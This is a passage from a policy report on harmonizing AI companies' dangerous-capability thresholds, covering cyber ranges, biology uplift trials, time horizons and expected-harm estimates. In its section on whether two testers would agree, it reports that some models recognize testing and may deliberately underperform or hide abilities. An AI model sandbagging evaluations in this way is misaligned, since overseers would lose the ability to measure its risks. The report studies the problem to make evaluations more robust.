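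A test whose pass rate jumps from 0% to 100% between two models is good enough for setting a minimum level, since slower developers will reach it later, but it is much less useful for ranking the leaders. Cost continues to distinguish models for longer. In Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

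Those prices also show that a real attacker could easily afford more tokens than a fixed test budget allows. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at the same rate 100 million would cost about $230. Testers could use the fixed budget to compare companies and add a few much longer runs to see how dangerous a model is.

Zero Energy was more realistic than The Last Ones, but it still had no security team to respond to the attack. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protective features, and the network used none of the cloud services that most organizations rely on. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI will correct this in future versions, which will improve the test, but the December results will not be directly comparable with later ones unless AISI retests the older models on the corrected version.

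Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points seem right, and they make it hard to say which real targets an AI that passes Zero Energy could break into.

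*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that useful tests now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. It acknowledges that defenders make a test much more expensive and that the results depend on their skill. Human defenders make the test a better measure of real risk, but a laboratory in Seoul and one in London would be running different tests. An automated defence that every laboratory could copy exactly would be a reasonable compromise, at least until models learned its patterns.

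Outsiders also need a version of the model with the relevant safeguards disabled, and for a closed model only the developer can provide one. AISI tested the two Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. So far it has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' too. Models with published weights are easier to test because testers can run them without the developer's permission. AISI tested such models on The Last Ones in July.

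### Why biology has no equivalent

Nobody can build a biological version of The Last Ones in which a model carries out a whole attack, because the final steps would involve making and spreading something dangerous. Testers have to examine parts of the process or use harmless substitutes instead. They also have almost no past cases to check their estimates against because, as Anterola and colleagues point out, sophisticated modern biological attacks have been very rare.

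The closest thing to a shared test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which both OpenAI and Anthropic use. The research organization SecureBio helped create it, and it covers practical laboratory problems rarely found in textbooks. Experts score about 22%, while the best models have risen from about 30% for GPT-4o to about 52% for GPT-5.5, which leaves room to measure further improvement.

The test's weakness is that knowing how to fix a failed experiment helps with only one stage of making a weapon. An attacker also has to obtain materials and do the physical work. GPT-4o already outscored the experts, so a floor set at expert performance would have applied to it, yet Anterola and colleagues' summary places it below OpenAI's High level. They therefore treat expert-level scores as necessary for a biological floor but not enough to trigger it.

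Anthropic's expert uplift trials measure more directly how much a model helps people, by comparing the laboratory protocols they produce with and without it. Protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning signal. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors.

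The trials are small, and the ratios were published without confidence intervals. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly meaningless, and the rise and fall between models may be too. No other company has run the same trial, so it is unknown whether Anthropic's ratio of 1.97 would have been 1.5 or 2.5 elsewhere.

A randomized trial published in February 2026 assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do hands-on laboratory work with or without AI models. The group with AI did not complete the whole series of tasks significantly more often. This is reassuring about the models tested, but they dated from mid-2025, and much stronger ones were in use when the results came out.

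A trial of that size can also miss a large effect if few people succeed. Suppose 5% of the unaided group would finish, about four people out of 76. If AI doubled that rate, about eight would finish in the group using it. Four extra successes could easily be chance, so the trial could not reliably detect even the doubling that Anthropic uses as its signal. A bigger trial could, but it would cost more and take longer, and newer models would be out by the time it was published.

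The biology tests get slower and harder to repeat as they come closer to measuring the real danger. Anterola and colleagues can only describe what a floor would look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack, and the model would reach the floor if, in the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios, it raised the overall chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two. The help would have to come at the stages where attackers now fail, since a better plan makes little difference to someone who cannot carry it out. Nobody has yet produced those estimates in a form that all the companies accept.

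### Tests of AI research run out at the top

For AI research, the most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. It puts every company's models on the same axis, as a common scale requires. But METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it could estimate only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours.

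To find the length at which a model fails half the time, testers need tasks that it fails. AISI also has too few of these for its cybersecurity time horizons, which use shorter exercises than the ranges. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on only a few of those six, so the lengths of the tasks are also uncertain.

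AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that they still fail some tasks. It says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models over time, but the published horizon describes what a model can do with a restricted token budget. It is therefore suitable for tracking a trend but unsafe as the trigger for a treaty obligation.

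Longer tasks would help for a while. AISI estimates that METR's horizons have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, though that estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If that rate held, raising the ceiling from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, would give METR roughly 14 more months before models reached it. METR would also need people willing to spend a month on a single task so that it could time them.

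A long time horizon is also only indirect evidence that a model has reached the companies' thresholds, which depend on whether it can replace research staff or greatly speed up progress. A model that finishes week-long programming jobs may still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. Time horizons would suit a lower tier, such as OpenAI's mid-career assistant, much better.

### Whether two testers would agree

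A treaty needs to account for how much two institutes' results for the same model are likely to differ. With few trials, the results could be far apart even if both institutes did everything correctly. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts and each institute gives it ten attempts on the same range, their success counts would differ by two or more about 39% of the time.

The national institutes have begun to work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, is a joint assessment of a Chinese model by the US and UK institutes. It compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, and gives 95% confidence intervals.

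This is a useful precedent because two governments agreed on a test and applied it to a model from a third country. But a joint assessment is designed to produce one set of findings, so it cannot show how much two separate assessments would differ. To measure that difference, the two institutes would have to test the same version of a model independently, with the same budget and number of trials, and publish both results before discussing them. The range is well suited to this comparison because it is scored by counting completions, which requires little judgment.

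Agreement between testers would not help if a model misled them both. Some models now recognize when they are being tested and may do worse on purpose. Anterola and colleagues think this could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than Opus 4.5. The Frontier Model Forum expects that developers will increasingly have to consider model abilities that undermine the tests.

A completed attack is solid evidence of ability, as long as the cyber range worked as intended, because a model cannot fake taking over a network. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the model may have been unable to finish it or may have chosen not to. Two institutes might therefore both record zero completions and agree on a grade that is wrong.

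A grade below a threshold should therefore require more evidence than a grade above it. OpenAI already does something like this in its biology tests, where it counts a model's refusals as successes. An international body could require developers to show, for example, that a model tries as hard on tests as it does on tasks that look like ordinary work. This check would be difficult to standardize, and a model good enough at hiding its abilities might still pass it.

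### A standard list of precursor abilities

Another approach is to test for the smaller skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous, instead of testing for the dangerous ability as a whole. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes replacing the companies' levels with a standard list of these "precursory capabilities". The list would be ordered to show how close a model is to the danger, and companies would commit in advance to protective measures at particular points on it.

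For example, to deceive its developers about its goals, a model must first understand its situation well enough to know that someone is checking. Testers could look for that understanding long before they could catch a model in an elaborate deception.

Pistillo suggests that developers first agree on a list of narrow skills through the Frontier Model Forum. International standards bodies such as ISO could then turn it into a formal standard, which company policies and laws would cite. Every company would test for the same skills, and outsiders could check for these more easily than for something like "meaningfully improved assistance". The list would also restore some of the early warning that the public lost when OpenAI dropped its Medium level.

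Pistillo accepts that researchers do not understand AI abilities well enough to be sure which skills lead to catastrophe, that experts may not agree, and that an ISO standard usually takes about three years. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a rate that would increase it about two-hundredfold in three years. Pistillo would start with the parts that experts already agree on, and notes that an industry group wrote one computing standard, called SERT, before ISO took it up. This would speed up the first version, but the standard would still need frequent updates.

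A deeper problem is that a precursor is a reliable warning only if the model cannot do without it. Zero Energy had no planned route, and the Astra models found their own, so a list based on the steps of The Last Ones might have missed some of what the models did. Similarly, in biology, Anterola and colleagues note that an attacker can complete some stages, such as obtaining materials, in more than one way. A model that lacked a listed skill could still be dangerous if it knew another method.

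The Virology Capabilities Test measures a precursor skill that matters for dangerous work. Models have passed the expert level on it, but no company has treated that alone as crossing a threshold. If companies treated every precursor this way, a model could have most of those on the list without crossing any threshold.

Precursors still seem useful below the first serious tier, where a false alarm has minor consequences. A developer whose model lacks several of them could skip the expensive tests, as the Frontier Model Forum already lets weaker models qualify by comparison with a stronger, already assessed model. A model that has most of them would go on to a full simulation where one exists, as in cybersecurity. In biology, the next step would still be a slow trial with human volunteers.

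## Converting the definitions into a common unit

Even if every laboratory ran a test the same way, it would measure only what a model can do. A government could not tell from the results how much damage to expect, or whether a model that passes a hacking test is more dangerous than one that passes a biology test. Some researchers have therefore tried to translate the companies' thresholds into one quantity, usually expected harm, meaning the average damage a model would add in a year.

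### Limits on risk and limits on ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, while a capability threshold doesn't specify how much harm would follow if a model reached it. Under the UK nuclear industry's risk thresholds, a yearly risk above one in 10,000 that a plant will kill a member of the public is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

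A risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about, and it can use the same unit for every hazard. A company that writes separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology could tolerate a hundred times more expected deaths from one than from the other without anyone noticing, because neither definition includes a number of deaths. Numerical predictions are also easier to correct. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends basing cyber thresholds on measurable probabilities for a similar reason.

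The main drawback is that nobody can estimate the risk well, because there is no accident history. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about the attackers. A company that has to stay under a limit has a reason to estimate low, and the inputs are so uncertain that a low estimate is easy to defend.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much harm is tolerable. Researchers then trace how a model could cause that harm and work out which ability would push the risk over the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and testers check for it. As long as the risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it.

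Companies have rarely worked in this order. In 2024 they mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. OpenAI has since put numbers on severe harm, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the company did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers find it harder to justify how strong their safeguards are when those safeguards are not tied to concrete scenarios of harm.

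### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to put OpenAI's ability-based cyber levels and Google DeepMind's harm-based level on the same scale. For each type of attack, the formula is

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average damage from a success. To find what a model adds, they compare the harm with and without it and sum the differences over all types of attack. They then multiply by an exposure factor for how freely attackers can use the model. The factor is 1 for public access, when anyone with an account can use the model. It is 2 if the developer publishes the weights, and a small fraction if only vetted customers get in.

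The conversion starts from the cost of cybercrime without AI. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. It then uses victim surveys and security spending to produce its own estimate of about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* breaks this down into about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in extra spending on defence.

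Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. They then estimate how many more attempts people would make with public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and how many of those attempts would succeed.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
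| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four types by elite and state attackers | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
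| Total | | | | $67.9 billion |

The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's 32-step range, which it completed in six of ten attempts. The total is about 14% of what cybercrime already costs. Publishing the model's weights would double the total to $136 billion. Filters on a public service would cut it to $39 billion, and limiting access to vetted customers would cut it to about $0.3 billion.

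Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure they take from new state laws on catastrophic AI risk. One billion is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, so safeguards would have to prevent roughly 98.5% of the harm that public access would allow. A limit of $500 million would lower the permitted share to about 0.74%.

These percentages are described as audit targets, with no claim that any existing programme meets them. The targets may be the most useful product of the exercise. "Trusted access" can describe almost any vetting scheme, but an auditor could in principle measure how often identity checks fail, how often users get past monitoring, and how many accounts are stolen.

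### How far to trust the 68 billion

Of the inputs, only the $500 billion figure and the cyber range result have much evidence behind them. Anterola and colleagues supplied most of the rest themselves, as they acknowledge. They chose the figures for the ten types to add up to $500 billion. The exposure factors for vetted access, which determine whether a vetting scheme passes, run from 0.1% for amateurs to 9% for state hackers and have no source.

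Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used a more careful version of the method in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates on one attack scenario, with a discussion in between, and ran simulations to carry the uncertainty through to the result. They still advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Anterola and colleagues have not yet run such simulations, so the only interval around their $67.9 billion figure comes from the baseline.

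The success rate against large companies is especially uncertain because the cyber range had no defenders. Anterola and colleagues use 60%, but they also calculate a rate of 8.4% by multiplying Murray and colleagues' estimates of the chance of passing each phase of a ransomware attack. At the lower rate, the two rows for large companies would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

The calculation also sets the benefits of defensive AI to zero. This matters most for phishing, malware and fraud, which make up 73% of the total and where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If it cancelled half of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $43 billion. If it cancelled all of it, $18 billion would remain, so they consider the conclusion about public access safe. Changing their other inputs as well could still overturn it. If defenders cancelled all the common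 crime, attacks on large companies succeeded at the 8.4% rate, and the true baseline were $100 billion, the added harm would be under $0.6 billion. The conclusion is fairly sturdy because overturning it this way takes all three assumptions together, but it does not hold under every reasonable choice of inputs.

Another simplification makes the total too low. Anterola and colleagues apply the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. Criminals who already carry out such attacks would presumably use the model too. If they reached the same success rates on the first six types in the table, they would add another $96 billion, more than doubling the total. So the $68 billion is not clearly an upper or lower limit.

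Even if every input were right, the result would barely distinguish between models. A model that never finished the cyber range would still add about $50 billion, because the common crimes don't depend on that ability. GPT-5.5 would add $56 billion and Mythos Preview $68 billion. Under public access, all three would exceed a $1 billion limit, which is only 0.2% of the baseline, so the limit wouldn't help a regulator choose a capability threshold. The forum question *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year* raises the same problem with a $10 billion limit. If cybercrime costs over a trillion dollars, a 1% gain in attackers' productivity would exceed that limit, and the poster wonders whether meaningful improvements to software should then be banned.

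Comparing the $68 billion with the legal figure is also a problem because the first is a yearly total and the second concerns a single incident. Most of the total comes from small crimes, such as phishing that causes losses of $10,000. Only two of the ten types of attack, disruption of critical infrastructure and a strategic attack on a whole country, cause more than $1 billion in damage in an average success. With the inputs that Anterola and colleagues chose, AI would add about 0.0026 successes of these two types a year, or one every 380 years. The real number of billion-dollar incidents would be higher, since some attacks of the other types would do far more damage than average. Still, by the same table, a model is 68 times over the limit if one adds up small losses and far below it if one considers only single incidents.

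Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. A model of large single events would fit the law better. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* attempts such a model for worms, programs that spread between machines on their own. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the very best exploits, worms that destroy data would plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year.

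These forecasts would all be hard to check afterwards. Lukošiūtė and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in cybercrime would add $100 billion, but warn that the data are too incomplete to show such a rise directly. A 14% rise would be even harder to detect.

The companies would still need to agree on a limit. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High, would add $56 billion a year in harm, well short of the "hundreds of billions" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The conversion cannot show whether the same model reaches Google DeepMind's level, because the company has not published a figure for "severe scale". Anterola and colleagues do not base their proposed cyber floor on the dollar calculation, and write that it would stand even if the harm figures changed.

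### Why biology gives no comparable number

The same formula applies to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of passing each one. If an attacker could complete a stage by more than one route, the researchers combine the chances of success for each route. For example, if two independent routes each work 10% of the time, the stage succeeds 19% of the time, so a risk model that considers only one route underestimates the attacker's chance of success.

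Finding numbers to put in is difficult. There have been so few past attacks that *N* is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole chain, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Researchers can use breach reports and victim surveys to roughly correct a bad cyber estimate, but biology has no equivalent. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts see further obstacles in uncertain biological data, variation between environments, and the practical know-how that laboratory work depends on.

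Asking experts is the usual substitute. A 2024 RAND study found no significant difference in viability between attack plans that teams made with and without AI models, but it scored whole plans, not separate stages. Murray and colleagues estimated stages separately, but only for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues give no figure, because no accepted study combines stage-by-stage estimates for biology with a stated baseline. A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research organization, is working on the problem for the EU.

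*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the expected harm from a single scenario, in which one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. The estimate draws on case studies, comparisons with other rare events, and interviews with experts. It assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers draw up plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory. The yearly chance of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

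This comes closest to the order that Koessler and colleagues recommend, because Righetti starts from an ability that a randomized trial could measure and estimates the harm that would follow. He concludes that the ability would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. His 90% range for yearly deaths with AI runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median of 8,000 deaths, compared with his 14,000. The summary on GovAI's website, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives different figures from the report: a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, and about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion. These estimates are too imprecise for a treaty to base a pass mark on, but they are good enough to show that the danger could be large.

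Righetti's $100 billion figure also shows the limits of a common unit. It is not far from the $68 billion for cybercrime, but the cyber figure reflects millions of thefts every year, while the biological one reflects a roughly 1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill about 2.5 million people. Governments may reasonably fear the catastrophe more. Many regulators already set separate limits for accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many, according to Koessler and colleagues. The states in a treaty would also have to agree on a dollar value for a human life or keep dollars and deaths as separate units.

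### Two speeds of AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues compare speeds of progress rather than estimating harm, because it has no precedent. OpenAI's Critical level includes progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate, described in terms of a year's progress.

A company moving at *k* times normal speed for *m* months makes (*k* − 1) × *m* months of extra progress, so five times normal speed for three months and twice normal speed for a year both give 12 extra months (4 × 3 and 1 × 12). The gains are equal whether progress adds a fixed amount each month or grows by a fixed percentage. If ability grows exponentially at a normal yearly rate *r*, the extra growth is a factor of e^(4*r* × ¼) in the first case and e^(*r* × 1) in the second, and both equal e^*r*.

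The match assumes that "several months" means three, since four would put OpenAI's level at 16 extra months of progress. It also assumes that normal speed is the same for both companies, although OpenAI measures against 2024 and Anthropic's earlier wording referred to 2018–2024. Google DeepMind's research level fits only because "substantially accelerating" could mean almost any speed.

Anterola and colleagues then propose a floor of progress at five times the trend for at least three months, which all three companies have in effect accepted. A company that meets this floor also makes the twelve extra months of progress that Anthropic's threshold implies. But as the table shows, a company can make that much extra progress without meeting the floor.

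| Speed | Time to gain 12 extra months | Reaches the fivefold floor? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 24 months | Never |
| 2 times | 12 months | Never |
| 3 times | 6 months | Never |
| 4 times | 4 months | Never |
| 5 times | 3 months | Yes |

A company that ran at twice normal speed for five years would gain five extra years of progress without reaching the floor. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, but the same doubling would not have counted under this floor. The calculation shows that the two thresholds can produce equal gains, but Anterola and colleagues use it to justify a rule based only on speed.

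A rule based on the gain would avoid this. For example, a company could cross the floor once it had made twelve extra months of progress within any one-year period. That would take three months at five times normal speed and a full year at twice normal speed. A company at 1.5 times normal speed would still not cross it, so governments would have to decide whether the twelve-month threshold was low enough.

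### Measuring the trend

Both rules need a measure of progress and a definition of normal progress. Anterola and colleagues use Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, so it can keep rising after models max out some of them. They would fit a line to each company's past scores to get its normal yearly gain. The period for this line has to stay fixed, because if it kept including recent years, a steady acceleration would raise the normal gain and the company might never appear to break the trend.

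The company's current speed is the gain between its newest leading model and one released at least three months earlier, divided by the time between the two releases. To cross the floor, this speed must be at least five times the normal speed.

Anterola and colleagues tried this on Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145, so the score rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the normal rate of 16.4, which they took from two older Claude models. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the floor.

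The result is a real example of the flaw. Over those 134 days, Anthropic made about seven extra months of progress. At that pace, it would have gained twelve extra months after about seven months of work but never reached the fivefold floor. The 2.66 itself is tentative, because it rests on four scores that Anterola and colleagues extracted, somewhat imprecisely, from Anthropic's document, and because a single strong model can make a short period look like a new trend.

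Companies could also lower their measured speed by delaying a release. A model that gained 30 points in 134 days would just cross the floor. If the company waited another 134 days to release it, the measured speed would halve. Using the date when training finished would help, but outsiders would need access to internal records to check that date. A company that had fallen behind could also exceed its own trend by catching up with rivals, without automating anything.

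The measurement does not establish that AI caused the acceleration, which might come from a large purchase of computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress adds to other risks whatever its cause. That is a fair reason to act, but the threshold would then cover progress in general rather than automated research. The floor also measures past gains, which the company made before the new model was available to help with research. Anterola and colleagues see this delay as a reason for every company to accept the floor, but it leaves less time to secure the models.

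### Whether a floor pulls strict companies down

A minimum that every company already accepts will usually be close to the weakest rule in the industry. Critics worry that stricter companies will loosen their rules to match. If governments adopted the fivefold floor, Anthropic would find it harder to justify the costs of a twofold threshold to its investors, and it could cite an international standard if it decided to relax that threshold.

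Anterola and colleagues reply that a floor leaves each company free to be stricter, and that companies already face pressure to relax their thresholds. A company can use a vague threshold that nobody can audit and still claim to be as careful as its rivals, who then have to loosen their own thresholds or fall behind. If outsiders could check companies against a floor, they could at least see which ones were below it.

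Measuring risk against rivals' models adds to the pressure. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls the unnoticed rise in total risk a "boiling frog" dynamic. A minimum standard would limit how risky the rival models used for comparison could be.

The proposed cyber floor would raise standards, because Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold. The AI research floor would add little for the three leading companies, whose speed thresholds are already either at least as strict or too vague to compare. It would mainly bind the six companies in METR's survey whose policies do not cover automated research, and those are less likely to reach fivefold speed first. For AI research, the risk that strict companies would relax their thresholds seems to outweigh the benefit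 of a floor.

Basing the floor on what companies have already agreed to also goes against the advice to decide first how much risk is tolerable. Governments could instead start by asking how much faster AI can improve before security teams, regulators and safety researchers fall behind. If the answer is twice the normal speed, a floor of five times is too high, even if every company would agree to it.

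## What voluntary commitments and new laws have made companies share

No government has yet decided how much risk from AI is too much. Since 2024, though, an international summit, an industry association, several legislatures and the White House have tried to bring the companies' rules closer together. Most leading developers outside China now publish thresholds for mostly the same hazards, but each company still writes its own.

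### Seoul: a promise to have thresholds

In May 2024, sixteen companies accepted the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish a framework with thresholds at which it would deem risks intolerable unless mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds, and to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

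The words "deemed by it" let each company decide what counts as intolerable. A company that considered only human extinction intolerable would comply as fully as one that also considered an attack on a single hospital intolerable. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition, although they promised to take input from outsiders such as governments when writing their own.

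The Seoul promise to stop is the same for everyone, but OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar promises in their own policies conditional on what their rivals do. These conditions don't necessarily break the Seoul promise, because a company that decides which risks are intolerable can choose to tolerate a risk its rivals are already taking. It is hard to see how a signatory could be in clear breach, short of publishing nothing.

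Some Seoul signatories seem to have published no framework. METR's December 2025 list of frameworks includes ten of the original sixteen companies. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung are among the six missing. So is Zhipu.ai, which Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* names among the Asian signatories and which was the only Chinese company in the original group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also found no framework from Zhipu (now called Z.ai), DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Its comparison covers frameworks published up to September 2025, so any of the three may have published one since. On this evidence, the one Chinese company among the original signatories has published no thresholds to compare with the American ones.

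Governments set a more ambitious goal at the same summit, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, OpenAI listed the outside standards that inform its document for regulators. The list includes ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but no threshold that governments have agreed on.

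### What the Frontier Model Forum's members agree on

The Frontier Model Forum's papers are the best record of what the big American developers have in common. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks*, which the Forum published in June 2025, describes an emerging consensus on three hazard areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems acting on their own in dangerous ways, including rapidly improving themselves. Every member's framework covers at least two of the three.

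The paper also describes two decisions that developers make. They first decide whether a model has crossed an "enabling capability threshold", the Forum's term for the level at which releasing a model without extra safeguards could enable extreme harm. OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's CCLs are examples. If a model has crossed the threshold, developers then decide whether their safeguards reduce the risk enough to release the model or continue training it.

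Members are much closer on deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold than on deciding whether its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. An inspector could not measure either standard, so two companies could agree that a model had crossed a threshold and still disagree about whether to release it.

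Companies agree most closely on biology. In its May 2025 brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, the Frontier Model Forum found nearly the same threshold in all six members' frameworks. It applies to a model that helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other available resources do. This is the only biological threshold that all six share. Several members also have thresholds for helping experts, but these differ.

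Members have not agreed on how much help counts as "significant" under this shared threshold, or on the baseline for measuring it. In May 2025, OpenAI compared against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta against whatever was publicly available at the time. Anthropic no longer states a baseline for known weapons, so members seem to agree even less now.

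### A looser consensus on cyberattacks

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported an "emerging consensus" on two cyber thresholds, one for models that significantly help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and one for systems that carry out whole attacks without human help. Each member's definition, quoted in the report, only partly supports this claim.

| Company | Mentions low-skilled attackers? | Mentions automated attacks? | Mentions finding unknown flaws? |
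|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No, "moderately skilled" | Only finding and exploiting flaws | Yes |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | No | Yes, "enhance or automate" | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | No |
| Meta | No | Yes, whole attacks | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Only parts of low-level attacks | Yes, at High |
| OpenAI | No | Yes, whole attacks | Yes, clearly at Critical |

Only Microsoft's definition mentions low-skilled attackers, and only Meta's and OpenAI's clearly describe a whole automated attack. Five of the six mention finding unknown flaws, so that would probably be a better shared marker. Members would still have to agree on where to place it, since Microsoft includes it at High and OpenAI mentions it only at Critical.

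The table also went out of date quickly. The Forum published it on 13 February, using wording from January. Eleven days later Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer included the cyber category the Forum had quoted.

The members also have few cyber tests in common. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members cite in their documents. The list is incomplete, but seven of the nine appear in only one member's documents, and none appears in the documents of all six.

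### A common scale for broken safeguards

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's other work in 2026 covers related problems, such as security for AI agents and incident reporting, according to its *Publications* list. In November, however, it released a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards.

Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from zero to three, for how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Together they give a rating from low to critical, much like the CVSS scores that security teams use for software flaws. The Forum wants teams to be able to compare ratings across developers. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

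This is the closest the companies have come to writing a common scale together, but it grades failures of safeguards rather than models. Its baseline also changes over time. A jailbreak scores zero for ability if it adds nothing to what attackers can already do with existing tools, so the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. A changing baseline makes sense for a team deciding what to fix first, but it would be a serious flaw in a treaty.

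### Why the Forum cannot set the standard alone

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists board members from six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six are American, and Nvidia and xAI are not on the list. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute.

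The Forum is also small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, and its papers do not bind its members. It reported that six companies agreed on a threshold, but it could not stop Anthropic from removing its own threshold eleven days later. The Forum promises standardized evaluation protocols on the page for its Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream, but the latest publication listed there dates from June 2025.

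The Frontier Model Forum has probably done more for shared measurement by funding tests. The $12 million AI Safety Fund, supported by the Forum's founding members and several philanthropies, helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI and Anthropic both use.

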